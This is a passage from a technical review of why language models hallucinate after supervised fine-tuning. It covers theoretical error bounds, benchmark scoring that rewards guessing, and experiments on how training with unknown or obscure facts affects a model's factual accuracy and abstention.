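The third row of the table supports Goldberg for ordinary demonstrations. But suppose the developer first finds out which 60 answers the model knows, keeps those demonstrations and changes the other 40 to "I don't know". The signal and the demonstrations now agree, and the same next-token loss trains the model to abstain on unknown questions with a probability near 100%. So Goldberg goes too far in concluding that truthful answers require RL. His argument applies only to demonstrations written without regard to what the model knows. He also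 gives SFT a role, because RL can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it. A later section covers how well developers can match demonstrations to a model's knowledge.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that, besides guessing, models also reproduce common human misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception will give the same wrong answer every time, so a test that checks only for consistency would count the misconception as knowledge.

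### A lower bound on errors

The argument so far has been about a demonstrator who knows more than the person or model imitating them. Kalai and colleagues show that the next-token loss leads to false statements even without such a demonstrator, and even if every training text is true. Their theorem is about pre-training, but it makes the imitation argument precise.

The idea is that a model which can't tell true statements from false ones can't reliably generate true ones. To measure how well it can tell them apart, the researchers define a classification test. Half the test items are true responses drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are false responses chosen uniformly at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier. If there are $|\mathcal{E}|$ possible false responses to a question, the test labels a response "valid" when the model gives it a probability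 above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The theorem is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a false response, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test. $\mathcal{V}_c$ and $\mathcal{E}_c$ are the sets of valid and false responses to prompt $c$, and an abstention counts as valid. The fraction is usually tiny. For example, a birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the fraction is 2/364, or about 0.005.

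The last term, $\delta$, measures a weak kind of calibration. The model gives some responses a probability above the cut-off, and $\delta$ is the difference between their combined share of the model's output and their combined share of the training data. Unlike calibration in the usual sense, $\delta$ doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct.

The proof treats the two kinds of classification mistake separately. The first is a false response above the cut-off. It adds at most $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ to the classification error rate, but the model generates it with probability at least $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it adds at least twice as much to err. The second is a true response below the cut-off. Suppose such responses make up 30% of the training data. If $\delta$ is zero, 30% of the model's output must also fall below the cut-off. Nearly all of that output must be false, because there are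 few true responses and each one below the cut-off has a tiny probability.

Consider questions about the birthdays of people the model has never read about. Say the training data gives a date 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. One model copies this rate and spreads the 90% evenly over all 365 dates. Another always abstains:

| Model | Test error | $\delta$ | Lower bound on false answers | Actual rate |
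|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the 10% abstention rate | 0.45 | 0 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0.45 | 0.90 | none (below zero) | 0 |

Both models have equally little knowledge and do equally badly on the test. The second abstains far more often than the training data does, which makes $\delta$ large, so the bound does not constrain it.

The next-token loss discourages that escape. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the size of the loss's slope when all the above-cut-off probabilities are scaled up or down together. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training hasn't finished. In the birthday example, a model that always abstains has an enormous loss on the 90% of texts that give a date, so training would push it back towards naming one.

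### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete estimate for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. Let sr be the fraction of training examples that are the only one to answer their question. With $N$ training examples, and with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

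The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the share not yet seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by two of the four researchers, had proved a related result, but its analysis did not include prompts or abstentions.

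The theorem treats errors in general, so it could cover harmful answers too. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), lists politeness, grammar and spelling as patterns that models learn with few errors. Requests for help with a crime also have features in common, so refusals should be easier for a model to classify correctly than birthdays.

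### What the theorem implies about SFT

The first bound holds for any source of valid text and any model, so it also applies when the training data is a set of SFT demonstrations. Kalai and colleagues compare their training examples to the dialogues developers use to train one model on another's answers. If SFT makes a model match demonstrators who answer nearly everything, and the model can't tell their true answers from false ones, it will produce false answers. Schulman and Goldberg reached the same conclusion.

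The theorem does not imply that SFT must cause hallucination. The base model is already subject to the bound and already guesses, so SFT on ordinary demonstrations might only leave that behaviour in place. The theorem cannot be used to tell whether SFT does this or makes the guessing worse.

The theorem also doesn't rule out demonstrations matched to the model's knowledge. Suppose the demonstrators answer exactly the questions the model knows and abstain on the rest. A model that copied them would put high probability on every response they gave and almost none on false ones. It would make no mistakes on the classification test, so the theorem would allow both its error rate and $\delta$ to be zero. The 2026 paper concludes that adding abstentions to the training data wouldn't solve most of the problem. But in its model of arbitrary facts, how often the training data includes abstentions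 on a question is unrelated to what the learner has learned, whereas a careful developer would match the abstentions to what the learner doesn't know.

The bound for facts that appear once transfers to SFT even less well. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.9, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. With a billion examples, that term is about 0.005. The formula also applies to a learner with no other source of facts, whereas SFT starts from a pre-trained model. Because almost every question in an SFT set appears only once, applying the formula to that set alone would wrongly predict errors on nearly everything.

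Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Vempala, one of the paper's four co-authors, likewise says in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that he sees no reason in principle why training after the base model couldn't reduce the rate to zero. Their 2025 paper reproduces OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 as evidence that later training moves models away from matching text. The charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RL and less so afterwards, but they don't isolate the effect of SFT.

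### Tests that reward guessing

Although models can learn to abstain, they still guess after much further training. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may score an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

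When a correct answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, a guess can only help. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. OpenAI's summary of the paper *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, although it made almost three times as many errors. If a wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

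The researchers propose stating a penalty in each question. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and an abstention scores zero, a model with probability $q$ of being right expects

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. With a penalty of three points, for instance, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

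Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring method affects whether a simple fix for errors looks worthwhile. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but accuracy fell for all four models, with GPT-5's dropping from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the fix. When scoring subtracted a point for each error, the same fix raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, and the other three models' scores also improved.

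Scoring rules of this kind don't enter the next-token loss, so they can't explain what a particular SFT run teaches, but they can affect which demonstrations and checkpoints developers keep. A model trained to abstain on all 40 of its unknown questions would lose any points it used to get from lucky guesses, so its SFT set would look slightly worse than one that taught it to guess. The experiment shows that this incentive exists, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how often it has determined what a developer trained on or released.

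## How much do models still hallucinate after supervised fine-tuning?

The amount of hallucination that remains after SFT depends mostly on whether the facts in an answer have to come from a supplied text or from the model's memory. OpenAI's early SFT models invented details about a supplied text in about 8% of answers, compared with 41% for the base models. But when recent SFT models write biographies from memory, about two-thirds of their claims lack support. Few of these studies ran the same test on the base model, so they are better evidence of how much hallucination remains after SFT than of how much SFT caused.

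### Inventing details about a supplied text

The reader who objected to Goldberg's argument pointed to InstructGPT, and the figures give the objection some support. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's blog post about the same models, reports hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT models and 17.2% for InstructGPT, which had also gone through RL. Ouyang and colleagues give 21% for InstructGPT in their paper, so the exact values deserve some caution, but the SFT models have the lowest rate with either figure.

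The test used prompts from OpenAI's customers that asked for something based on a supplied text, such as a summary. For each answer, a contractor marked whether it contained information that wasn't in the text. Prompts of this kind (summaries, questions about a passage and extraction tasks) made up less than 9% of the customer prompts that contractors sorted by type. Because they had so little data, Ouyang and colleagues combined the results for models of three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters.

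A base model can do badly on this test because it doesn't attempt the task. In one example from the paper, GPT-3 was given a news report on unemployment and asked for one positive and one negative trend. It continued the article instead, adding statistics about long-term unemployment and a quotation from a former Federal Reserve economist, none of which were in the report. SFT teaches a model to answer the request, which gets rid of this kind of invention whether or not the model has become more reliable about facts.

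The same example shows that people make these mistakes too. The contractor's demonstration says jobless claims rose from 860,000 to 870,000, but the report gives the first figure as 866,000. InstructGPT's answer says recent job gains were greater than in earlier months, but the report says they had slowed.

Shorter answers may also account for some of the improvement, since a contractor marked each answer as a whole and a short answer contains fewer statements that could be wrong. In a separate toxicity test, the SFT model's continuations were the least toxic of any model's but also fitted the prompt worst, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was producing very short or degenerate text. They don't report whether its summaries had the same problem.

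The results are less encouraging on public reading tests, which score an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the 175-billion-parameter model scored lower after SFT on SQuADv2 (from 64.3 to 57.7) and DROP (from 27.5 to 15.8), and higher on QuAC (from 42.6 to 45.2). A correct answer in a full sentence loses points if the reference is two words long, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean the model made up more. But they make it hard to claim that SFT taught the model to read more accurately.

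InstructGPT is good evidence that SFT on ordinary demonstrations can reduce one important kind of hallucination. This result doesn't weaken the guessing argument, which applies only when a model has to answer from memory.

### Fewer false answers, but hardly more useful ones

Ouyang and colleagues did test the models from memory on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A grading model judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The results for the largest models, with six worked examples in the prompt, were:

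| 175-billion-parameter model | False | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.6% | 3.3% | 25.1% |
| After SFT | 48.5% | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| InstructGPT | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% |

SFT removed about a third of the false answers, but replaced nearly all of those with uninformative answers. The share of useful true answers rose by only two percentage points. The reduction in false answers also depended on model size. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered the share of false answers only from 68.8% to 67.6%.

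When instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the largest SFT model gave true answers 85.2% of the time, but only 20.6% of its answers were both true and informative, slightly below GPT-3's 24.2% with the same prompt. The SFT model declined to answer more often but was no better at identifying the questions it could answer.

### One model after SFT, DPO and RL

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compares the published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model after SFT, after DPO and after RL, using two sets of 500 prompts. The Biography prompts ask for the life story of a person who has a Wikipedia page. The WildHalu prompts are about people and things from many fields, including computing, finance and geography. About half of these people and things have no Wikipedia page.

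GPT-4 split each answer into separate claims, and GPT-4o-mini checked each claim against retrieved evidence. The results exclude claims that GPT-4o-mini couldn't decide.

| Checkpoint | WildHalu: abstentions | WildHalu: claims supported | Biography: abstentions | Biography: claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7 | 77.9% | 9 | 30.7% |
| DPO | 25 | 76.6% | 200 | 45.7% |
| RL | 29 | 78.5% | 229 | 51.8% |

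Training after SFT made almost no difference on WildHalu. The published percentages and totals imply about 2,000 unsupported claims after SFT, 2,300 after DPO and 2,000 after RL. On biographies, the share of supported claims rose by 21 percentage points, but the number of people the model abstained on also rose, from 9 to 229.

Abstaining can raise the share of supported claims without making any biography more accurate. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies of equal length, half about well-known people, with 60% of claims supported, and half about obscure people, with 10% supported. Overall, 35% of its claims are supported. If the model then abstains on 40 of the obscure people, the share rises to 52%, even though the remaining 60 biographies are unchanged.

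Writing fewer biographies can't be the whole explanation for Olmo 3, because that alone would have lowered the total number of supported claims. The total instead rose from 4,638 after SFT to 5,230 after DPO, even though the model wrote 191 fewer biographies. The average biography contained about 9 supported and 21 unsupported claims after SFT, 17 and 21 after DPO, and 18 and 17 after RL.

The later checkpoints gave more correct information about the people they wrote about. But we'd expect some of that increase if they had dropped the people they had learned least about, since there is more to learn about famous people. Separating the two effects would require comparing the checkpoints only on people all three wrote about.

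Some scores understate hallucination because they give credit for abstaining. Becker and colleagues also report FActScore, which averages the supported share over all 500 prompts and counts each abstention as fully supported. On biographies, it rises from 34.7 after SFT to 72.4 after RL. Without the credit for abstaining, the scores work out to 33.5 and 49.1. It's reasonable to reward a model for not inventing a life story, but a score of 72.4 doesn't mean that 72% of what the model writes is true.

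The large difference between the two test sets doesn't necessarily mean that the SFT model knows much more about WildHalu's subjects than about the people in Biography. The people may well be harder, since their biographies call for many rarely mentioned facts. The difference may also come partly from the checker's evidence. It used Google Search results for WildHalu but only the person's Wikipedia page for each biography, so it could fail to find support for a true claim that the page leaves out. The 30.7% is therefore probably too low as an estimate of how many claims were true. The comparison between checkpoints is safer because the same checker evaluated all three.

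The comparison starts with the Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint and omits the base model, so it can't show whether SFT made the biographies better or worse. But even after training on a modern SFT set, built with far more resources than InstructGPT's, the model almost never abstained, and less than a third of its biographical claims were supported. A later section covers why DPO and RL change this.

### Does more SFT data help?

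Becker and colleagues also ran SFT themselves on two base models, using 3,468 opening exchanges from OASST1, a public set of conversations written by volunteers. They trained a second version of one of these models, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, on the much larger Tülu 3 mixture. The official SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 allows a similar comparison, since its SFT set had about 2.15 million prompts, roughly 600 times as many as they took from OASST1.

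| Base model | SFT data | WildHalu: claims supported | Biography: claims supported | Biography: number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | OASST1 | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Tülu 3 | 79.1% | 34.4% | 2,689 |
| Olmo 3 7B | OASST1 | 77.9% | 37.3% | 5,347 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Official SFT set | 77.9% | 30.7% | 4,638 |

Training on the larger sets improved WildHalu results slightly at best and made biography results slightly worse. None of the four models abstained on more than nine of the 500 people. The extra data still helped with instruction following. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, Qwen 3 scored 57.5% after training on OASST1 and 71.7% after training on Tülu 3.

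The Tülu 3 model looks better than the OASST1 model if we count unsupported claims per biography instead of measuring their share of all claims. It wrote about 16 claims per biography, of which 10 were unsupported, whereas the OASST1 model wrote about 28, of which 18 were unsupported. But its claims were about as likely to be unsupported, and its biographies contained fewer supported claims, about 6 compared with 10.

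The datasets in these comparisons differ in size, but also in topic, answer length and who wrote the answers. The official Olmo 3 checkpoint had also been through an earlier round of SFT on worked reasoning. The results therefore don't rule out that more demonstrations of the right kind would help, but they count against the idea that hallucination after SFT comes from using too few examples and will go away with more of them.

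Alibaba's finished version of Qwen 3 4B did much better, with 60.5% of its biographical claims supported and 243 abstentions. Becker and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, because the finished model was trained on different data and in different stages, and may have seen the test material. Still, like the later Olmo 3 checkpoints, it combined a higher supported share with abstention on nearly half the people.

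### Copying the answers of a stronger model

Many SFT datasets contain answers written by a stronger model, and Schulman and Goldberg both expected training on them to teach a weaker model to guess. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how such imitation affects accuracy. The researchers ran SFT on ChatGPT's answers, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion.

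They built a broad training set from conversations that users had posted online, and a narrow one of 6,000 short factual questions. ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answers in the narrow set, following the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts about Wikipedia topics. The LLaMA models then scored as follows on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT itself scored 31:

| Model | Before SFT | After the broad set | After the narrow set |
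|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on the broad set made the models less accurate on factual questions, but people reading their answers didn't notice. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Adding more imitation data barely changed these ratings, but using a larger base model improved them.

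The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. According to GPT-4, 57% of the base model's answers had an authoritative tone, compared with 98% or 99% after imitation. In one example, the best imitation model answered a question about how one RL algorithm improves on another. It copied ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but Gudibande and colleagues judged the whole answer inaccurate.

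This supports part of the guessing argument, since the models picked up their teacher's confidence without its knowledge. But the accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Natural Questions requires an exact match with a reference answer of a few words, and a model trained on long conversational replies could lose points for its phrasing. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational training data conflicts with the tests. The narrow set taught short answers, which could explain part of its gain.

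Accuracy also counts abstentions as errors, so we can't tell from a drop from 17 to 10 how many more false claims the model made. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid training a model to imitate better-informed ones because this teaches it to guess, but they take that idea from Schulman, Goldberg and others and don't test it separately.

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, came closer by counting wrong answers and abstentions separately. They asked LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B a large set of trivia questions, kept each model's correct answers as demonstrations, and replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know". This gave them a training set matched to each model's knowledge. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each set and tested it on 17,524 new questions.

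The table below averages their results over five checkpoints, one after each pass through the data.

| Training set matched to | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small model itself | 704 (4.0%) | 7,043 (40.2%) | 9,777 (55.8%) |
| The larger model | 1,491 (8.5%) | 7,830 (44.7%) | 8,202 (46.8%) |

With the larger model's answers, the small model gave 125% more wrong answers on average, with increases ranging from 44% to 234% depending on the checkpoint. But it also attempted about 1,570 more questions and got almost exactly half of these right. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the extra answers have almost no net effect on the score. Whether the extra guessing did harm therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

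Wee and Baghdadi take the result as confirming that a mismatch in knowledge causes hallucination. The result fits that idea but has a simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge. The larger model knew more answers, so its training set contained fewer examples of "I don't know", and the small model may just have copied that lower rate of abstention. A third training set, with the small model's own answers but the larger model's rate of abstention, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

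### Supplied texts, familiar facts and obscure facts

For tasks based on a supplied text, the InstructGPT result gives good reason to expect models to make up less information after SFT, though it comes from only one model family from 2022.

SFT appears to cause only small losses on familiar facts. Accuracy on known facts fell slightly in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. *The Alignment Paradox* tracked confident errors, which became more common after SFT but stayed rare. A user asking about capitals or famous films would rarely run into either problem.

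Most of the remaining hallucination involves obscure facts, and tests with nonsense questions suggest this is because the models often answer when they should decline. Becker and colleagues tested their OASST1 version of Qwen 3 on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. It declined 44% of questions about concepts with invented names and 57% of those with a false premise. In a third set, the unanswerable questions were ordinary ones with a noun replaced by something that doesn't exist. The model declined 51% of these, but it also declined about 24% of the answerable questions in that set.

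An SFT model can thus abstain fairly often when a question's wording contains a cue to do so. A request for a little-known chemist's biography contains no such cue, because it is worded just like a request for Marie Curie's. The same Qwen 3 model abstained on only 4 of the 500 biographies, and 64% of the claims in the other 496 were unsupported.

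## Does training on facts a model does not know create new hallucinations?

Yes, a model trained on facts it doesn't know gets some questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. In most experiments the drop in accuracy is small if training stops early, and much larger once the model has memorised the new facts. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have learned to guess, or the new facts may have disturbed old ones that depend on the same weights.

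### Sorting questions by how well the model knows the answer

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They had PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, answer short questions from memory. The questions were generated from the Wikidata database and covered facts such as where a person was born or who founded a company.

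They first measured what the base model knew. They put each question to it with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples of the same type. For every prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | The base model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
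| Highly known | Most probable answer is right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer is never right, but some samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% |

One unknown question was where a place called Benedict is. The base model was already guessing before any fine-tuning. Its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County.

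Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, and varied the share of unknown facts from none to all. They trained the model for up to 50 epochs, by which point it could reproduce every training answer. They also recorded the result at early stopping, the epoch with the best score on a separate set of questions, usually after five to ten epochs.

The test questions were about people, places and works that the training sets didn't mention, so training couldn't teach the model the answers. When one fine-tuned model scored lower than another, it was mostly because it had lost answers the base model could give. Gekhman and colleagues, and later Kaplan and colleagues, count those losses as hallucinations.

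### Little harm early in training, much more later

Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose. But the training sets were a fixed size, so those with more unknown facts also had fewer known ones, which could also explain the drop. To separate the two effects, the researchers deleted the unknown facts from each set and trained on what was left. With early stopping, this made almost no difference, so the unknown facts had neither helped nor hurt. After 50 epochs, the models trained with unknown facts were clearly less accurate than those trained without them.

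The timing matters because models learn unknown facts slowly. At early stopping, the model correctly answered most of the known training questions but only a few of the unknown ones. The damage came later, as it memorised the remaining unknown answers.

The researchers also trained on one category at a time. The table gives accuracy on the whole test set, and on the part that the base model knew best:

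| Training set | All questions: early stop | All questions: 50 epochs | Highly known: early stop | Highly known: 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix of all four | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After 50 epochs of training only on unknown facts, a model got wrong 44% of the questions that the base model had answered correctly with every prompt. But few developers would train on unknown facts alone. With the natural mix, in which about a third of the facts were unknown, 50 epochs lowered accuracy on the same questions by only 2.5 points.

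Training on facts that the base model knew only with some prompts gave better results than training on the facts it knew best. It improved the model's accuracy on other facts of this kind from 60.1% to 69.9% at early stopping. A developer who kept only the best-known facts would lose that improvement.

To estimate the cost of each memorised fact, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results from every epoch and every mixture:

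$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned to answer correctly. Learning unknown facts equal in number to a tenth of the training set lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points, while learning the same number of known facts raises it by about 0.7. The linear fit accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but it is less accurate at the extremes. For a model that has memorised a training set of only unknown facts, it predicts 28.6%, but the measured score was 25.8%.

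The harm also spread to other types of question. The researchers kept seven types out of the training set, such as who founded a company, and found the same pattern, with losses of up to six points versus up to 14 on the types used in training. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers it has no basis for, since facts about where places are have little to do with who founded a company.

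In a last experiment, the researchers took the training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and changed the answers to those facts to "I don't know". At early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 epochs, 61.8% of its answers were still right, so longer training no longer reduced this accuracy. But at early stopping it correctly answered 36% of all test questions (58.7% × 61.8%), compared with 43% for the model trained on the original answers. Wrong answers fell much more, from 57% to 22%.

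The study is limited to one model, one-line answers and training only on factual questions, whereas a real SFT set contains many other tasks. It also trained the model for fifty epochs, which is far longer than usual. If the harm appeared only after such long training, developers could mostly ignore it.

### Harm from shorter training and from half-remembered facts

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found large losses after only three epochs, which they consider a typical length. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and taught the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model about 2,000 of them through further pre-training. They then ran SFT on questions about half of those 2,000 and about the people left out of the pre-training.

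When every training fact of one type was new, such as every university, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Dang and colleagues say the model learns most of the new facts within 20 epochs, so much of this loss probably came before it had memorised them. This result is more worrying than Gekhman's. It may partly reflect the method, since newly learned facts about invented people could be easier to disturb than facts from ordinary pre-training. However, the researchers saw the same patterns with real facts and checked the main results on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

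They also found that the overall share of new facts mattered less than whether a type of fact was entirely new. A few new facts about universities did much more damage when the training set contained no familiar ones.

Fine-tuning on facts that a model has already seen in pre-training can also do harm if the model stored them poorly. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) studied such facts in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. In a small simulation where every fact had appeared in pre-training, fine-tuning on the rarest facts gave accuracy about 10 points lower than fine-tuning on the most common ones.

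They then tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on real questions about countries, sports and occupations. Both training sets used only questions whose answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor", so that the sets differed only in how well known their subjects were. One set asked about well-known subjects (for example, the country of Chrysler) and the other about obscure ones (for example, the occupation of Edwin Wallock). On test questions with other answers, the model scored 44.5% after training on well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones.

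Both scores were well above the 20.1% that the model got without fine-tuning or worked examples, so fine-tuning on obscure facts was still better than no fine-tuning. Long training can't explain the gap between the two scores, because Ghosal and colleagues chose the stopping point and other settings separately for each training set.

Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives each earlier word when predicting the next one. A model can answer a question about Edwin Wallock's occupation by using what it has stored about his name, or by ignoring the name and giving a common occupation, such as "actor". If the name is only weakly linked to the right answer, the second method lowers the loss more, so training shifts attention from the name to the word "occupation". That shift also affects the model's answers about other people's occupations.

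Ghosal and colleagues prove this for a simplified model with one layer. If $S$ measures how strongly a name is associated with its correct answer, the model can get the fact wrong once its attention to the name falls below $d/S$, where $d$ is a constant. Weakly stored facts have a small $S$, so a smaller drop in attention can make the model get them wrong. The results on Llama 2 fit this, since the two training sets gave similar accuracy on the most popular fifth of test subjects but different accuracy on less popular ones.

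Dang and colleagues also saw attention to names fall as the share of new facts rose. When they added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values, the model lost fewer known facts. But on real-world questions, accuracy recovered even though attention to names fell further, so reduced attention to names can't fully explain the loss of accuracy.

Their most useful result is a simple way to restore accuracy. They trained a model on new facts, then used known facts for the last 20% of the training data. Its accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and much better than when they shuffled the same data together. Accuracy recovered even on types of fact that the final portion didn't cover. The model can't have relearned those facts from the final portion, so it must still have had them stored but been failing to retrieve them.

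### Invented place names and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues looked for the cause of this effect, using a method from Gekhman's study to sort known from unknown facts. They first reproduced the effect by training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. There was no such fall when they left the unknown facts out.

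Larger models lost somewhat less. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 ended at about 85%, compared with 95% to 97% when trained only on known facts. The loss was greater for facts that the base model had known less firmly, at about 21 points on the smallest model.

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations:

- **Learned guessing.** This is Schulman and Goldberg's argument. If it is right, equal numbers of unknown facts should do equal harm, whatever the facts are about.
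- **Limited capacity.** The model has room for only so many facts, and new ones push out old ones. The harm should then depend on how many facts the model learns.
- **Interference.** The model represents similar names in similar ways, so changing its answer for one name also changes its answer for others like it. The harm should then depend on how much the new names resemble familiar ones.

To separate these, they made up places and assigned each to a real country. Half of the experiments used names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. The other half used random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model was always asked which country a place was in, and it learned all the new facts in both cases.

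After training on a million new facts about places with name-like labels, the model scored 39 points lower on real places it had known. When the new facts were about identifiers instead, its score fell by only 0 to 4 points, however many identifiers there were. This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause of the larger drop, because the model stored a million facts about identifiers and lost almost nothing.

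A further test used names that were partly random. With 10,000 new facts each, the losses increased with how closely the base model's representations of the new names resembled those of real cities:

| New names | Similarity to real cities before training | Points lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
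| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Changing the answers made little difference. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones or random labels, name-like places still caused losses of 38 to 41 points, and identifiers about 4. This counts against an older explanation from *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023), that fine-tuned models give rare answers from the training set too often. That can still happen in other settings, but it can't explain losses that stay nearly the same when the answers change.

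### How learning about Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, a single store $W$ that links names to answers. Each name $x$ has a key $k_x$, the model's internal representation of it, and each answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$. The score for answer $y$ is $u_y^\top W k_x$, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score.

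Training on a new fact adds a term to the store. For a different, older name, the resulting change in the score of answer $y$ is approximately

$$\Delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{new}} - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{new}},\; k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $u_{\text{new}}$ is the direction of the new answer, and $\bar{u}$ is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The first part measures how strongly training pushes towards the new answer, and the second measures the overlap between the two names' keys. Ren and Sutherland's general formula for SFT has the same structure.

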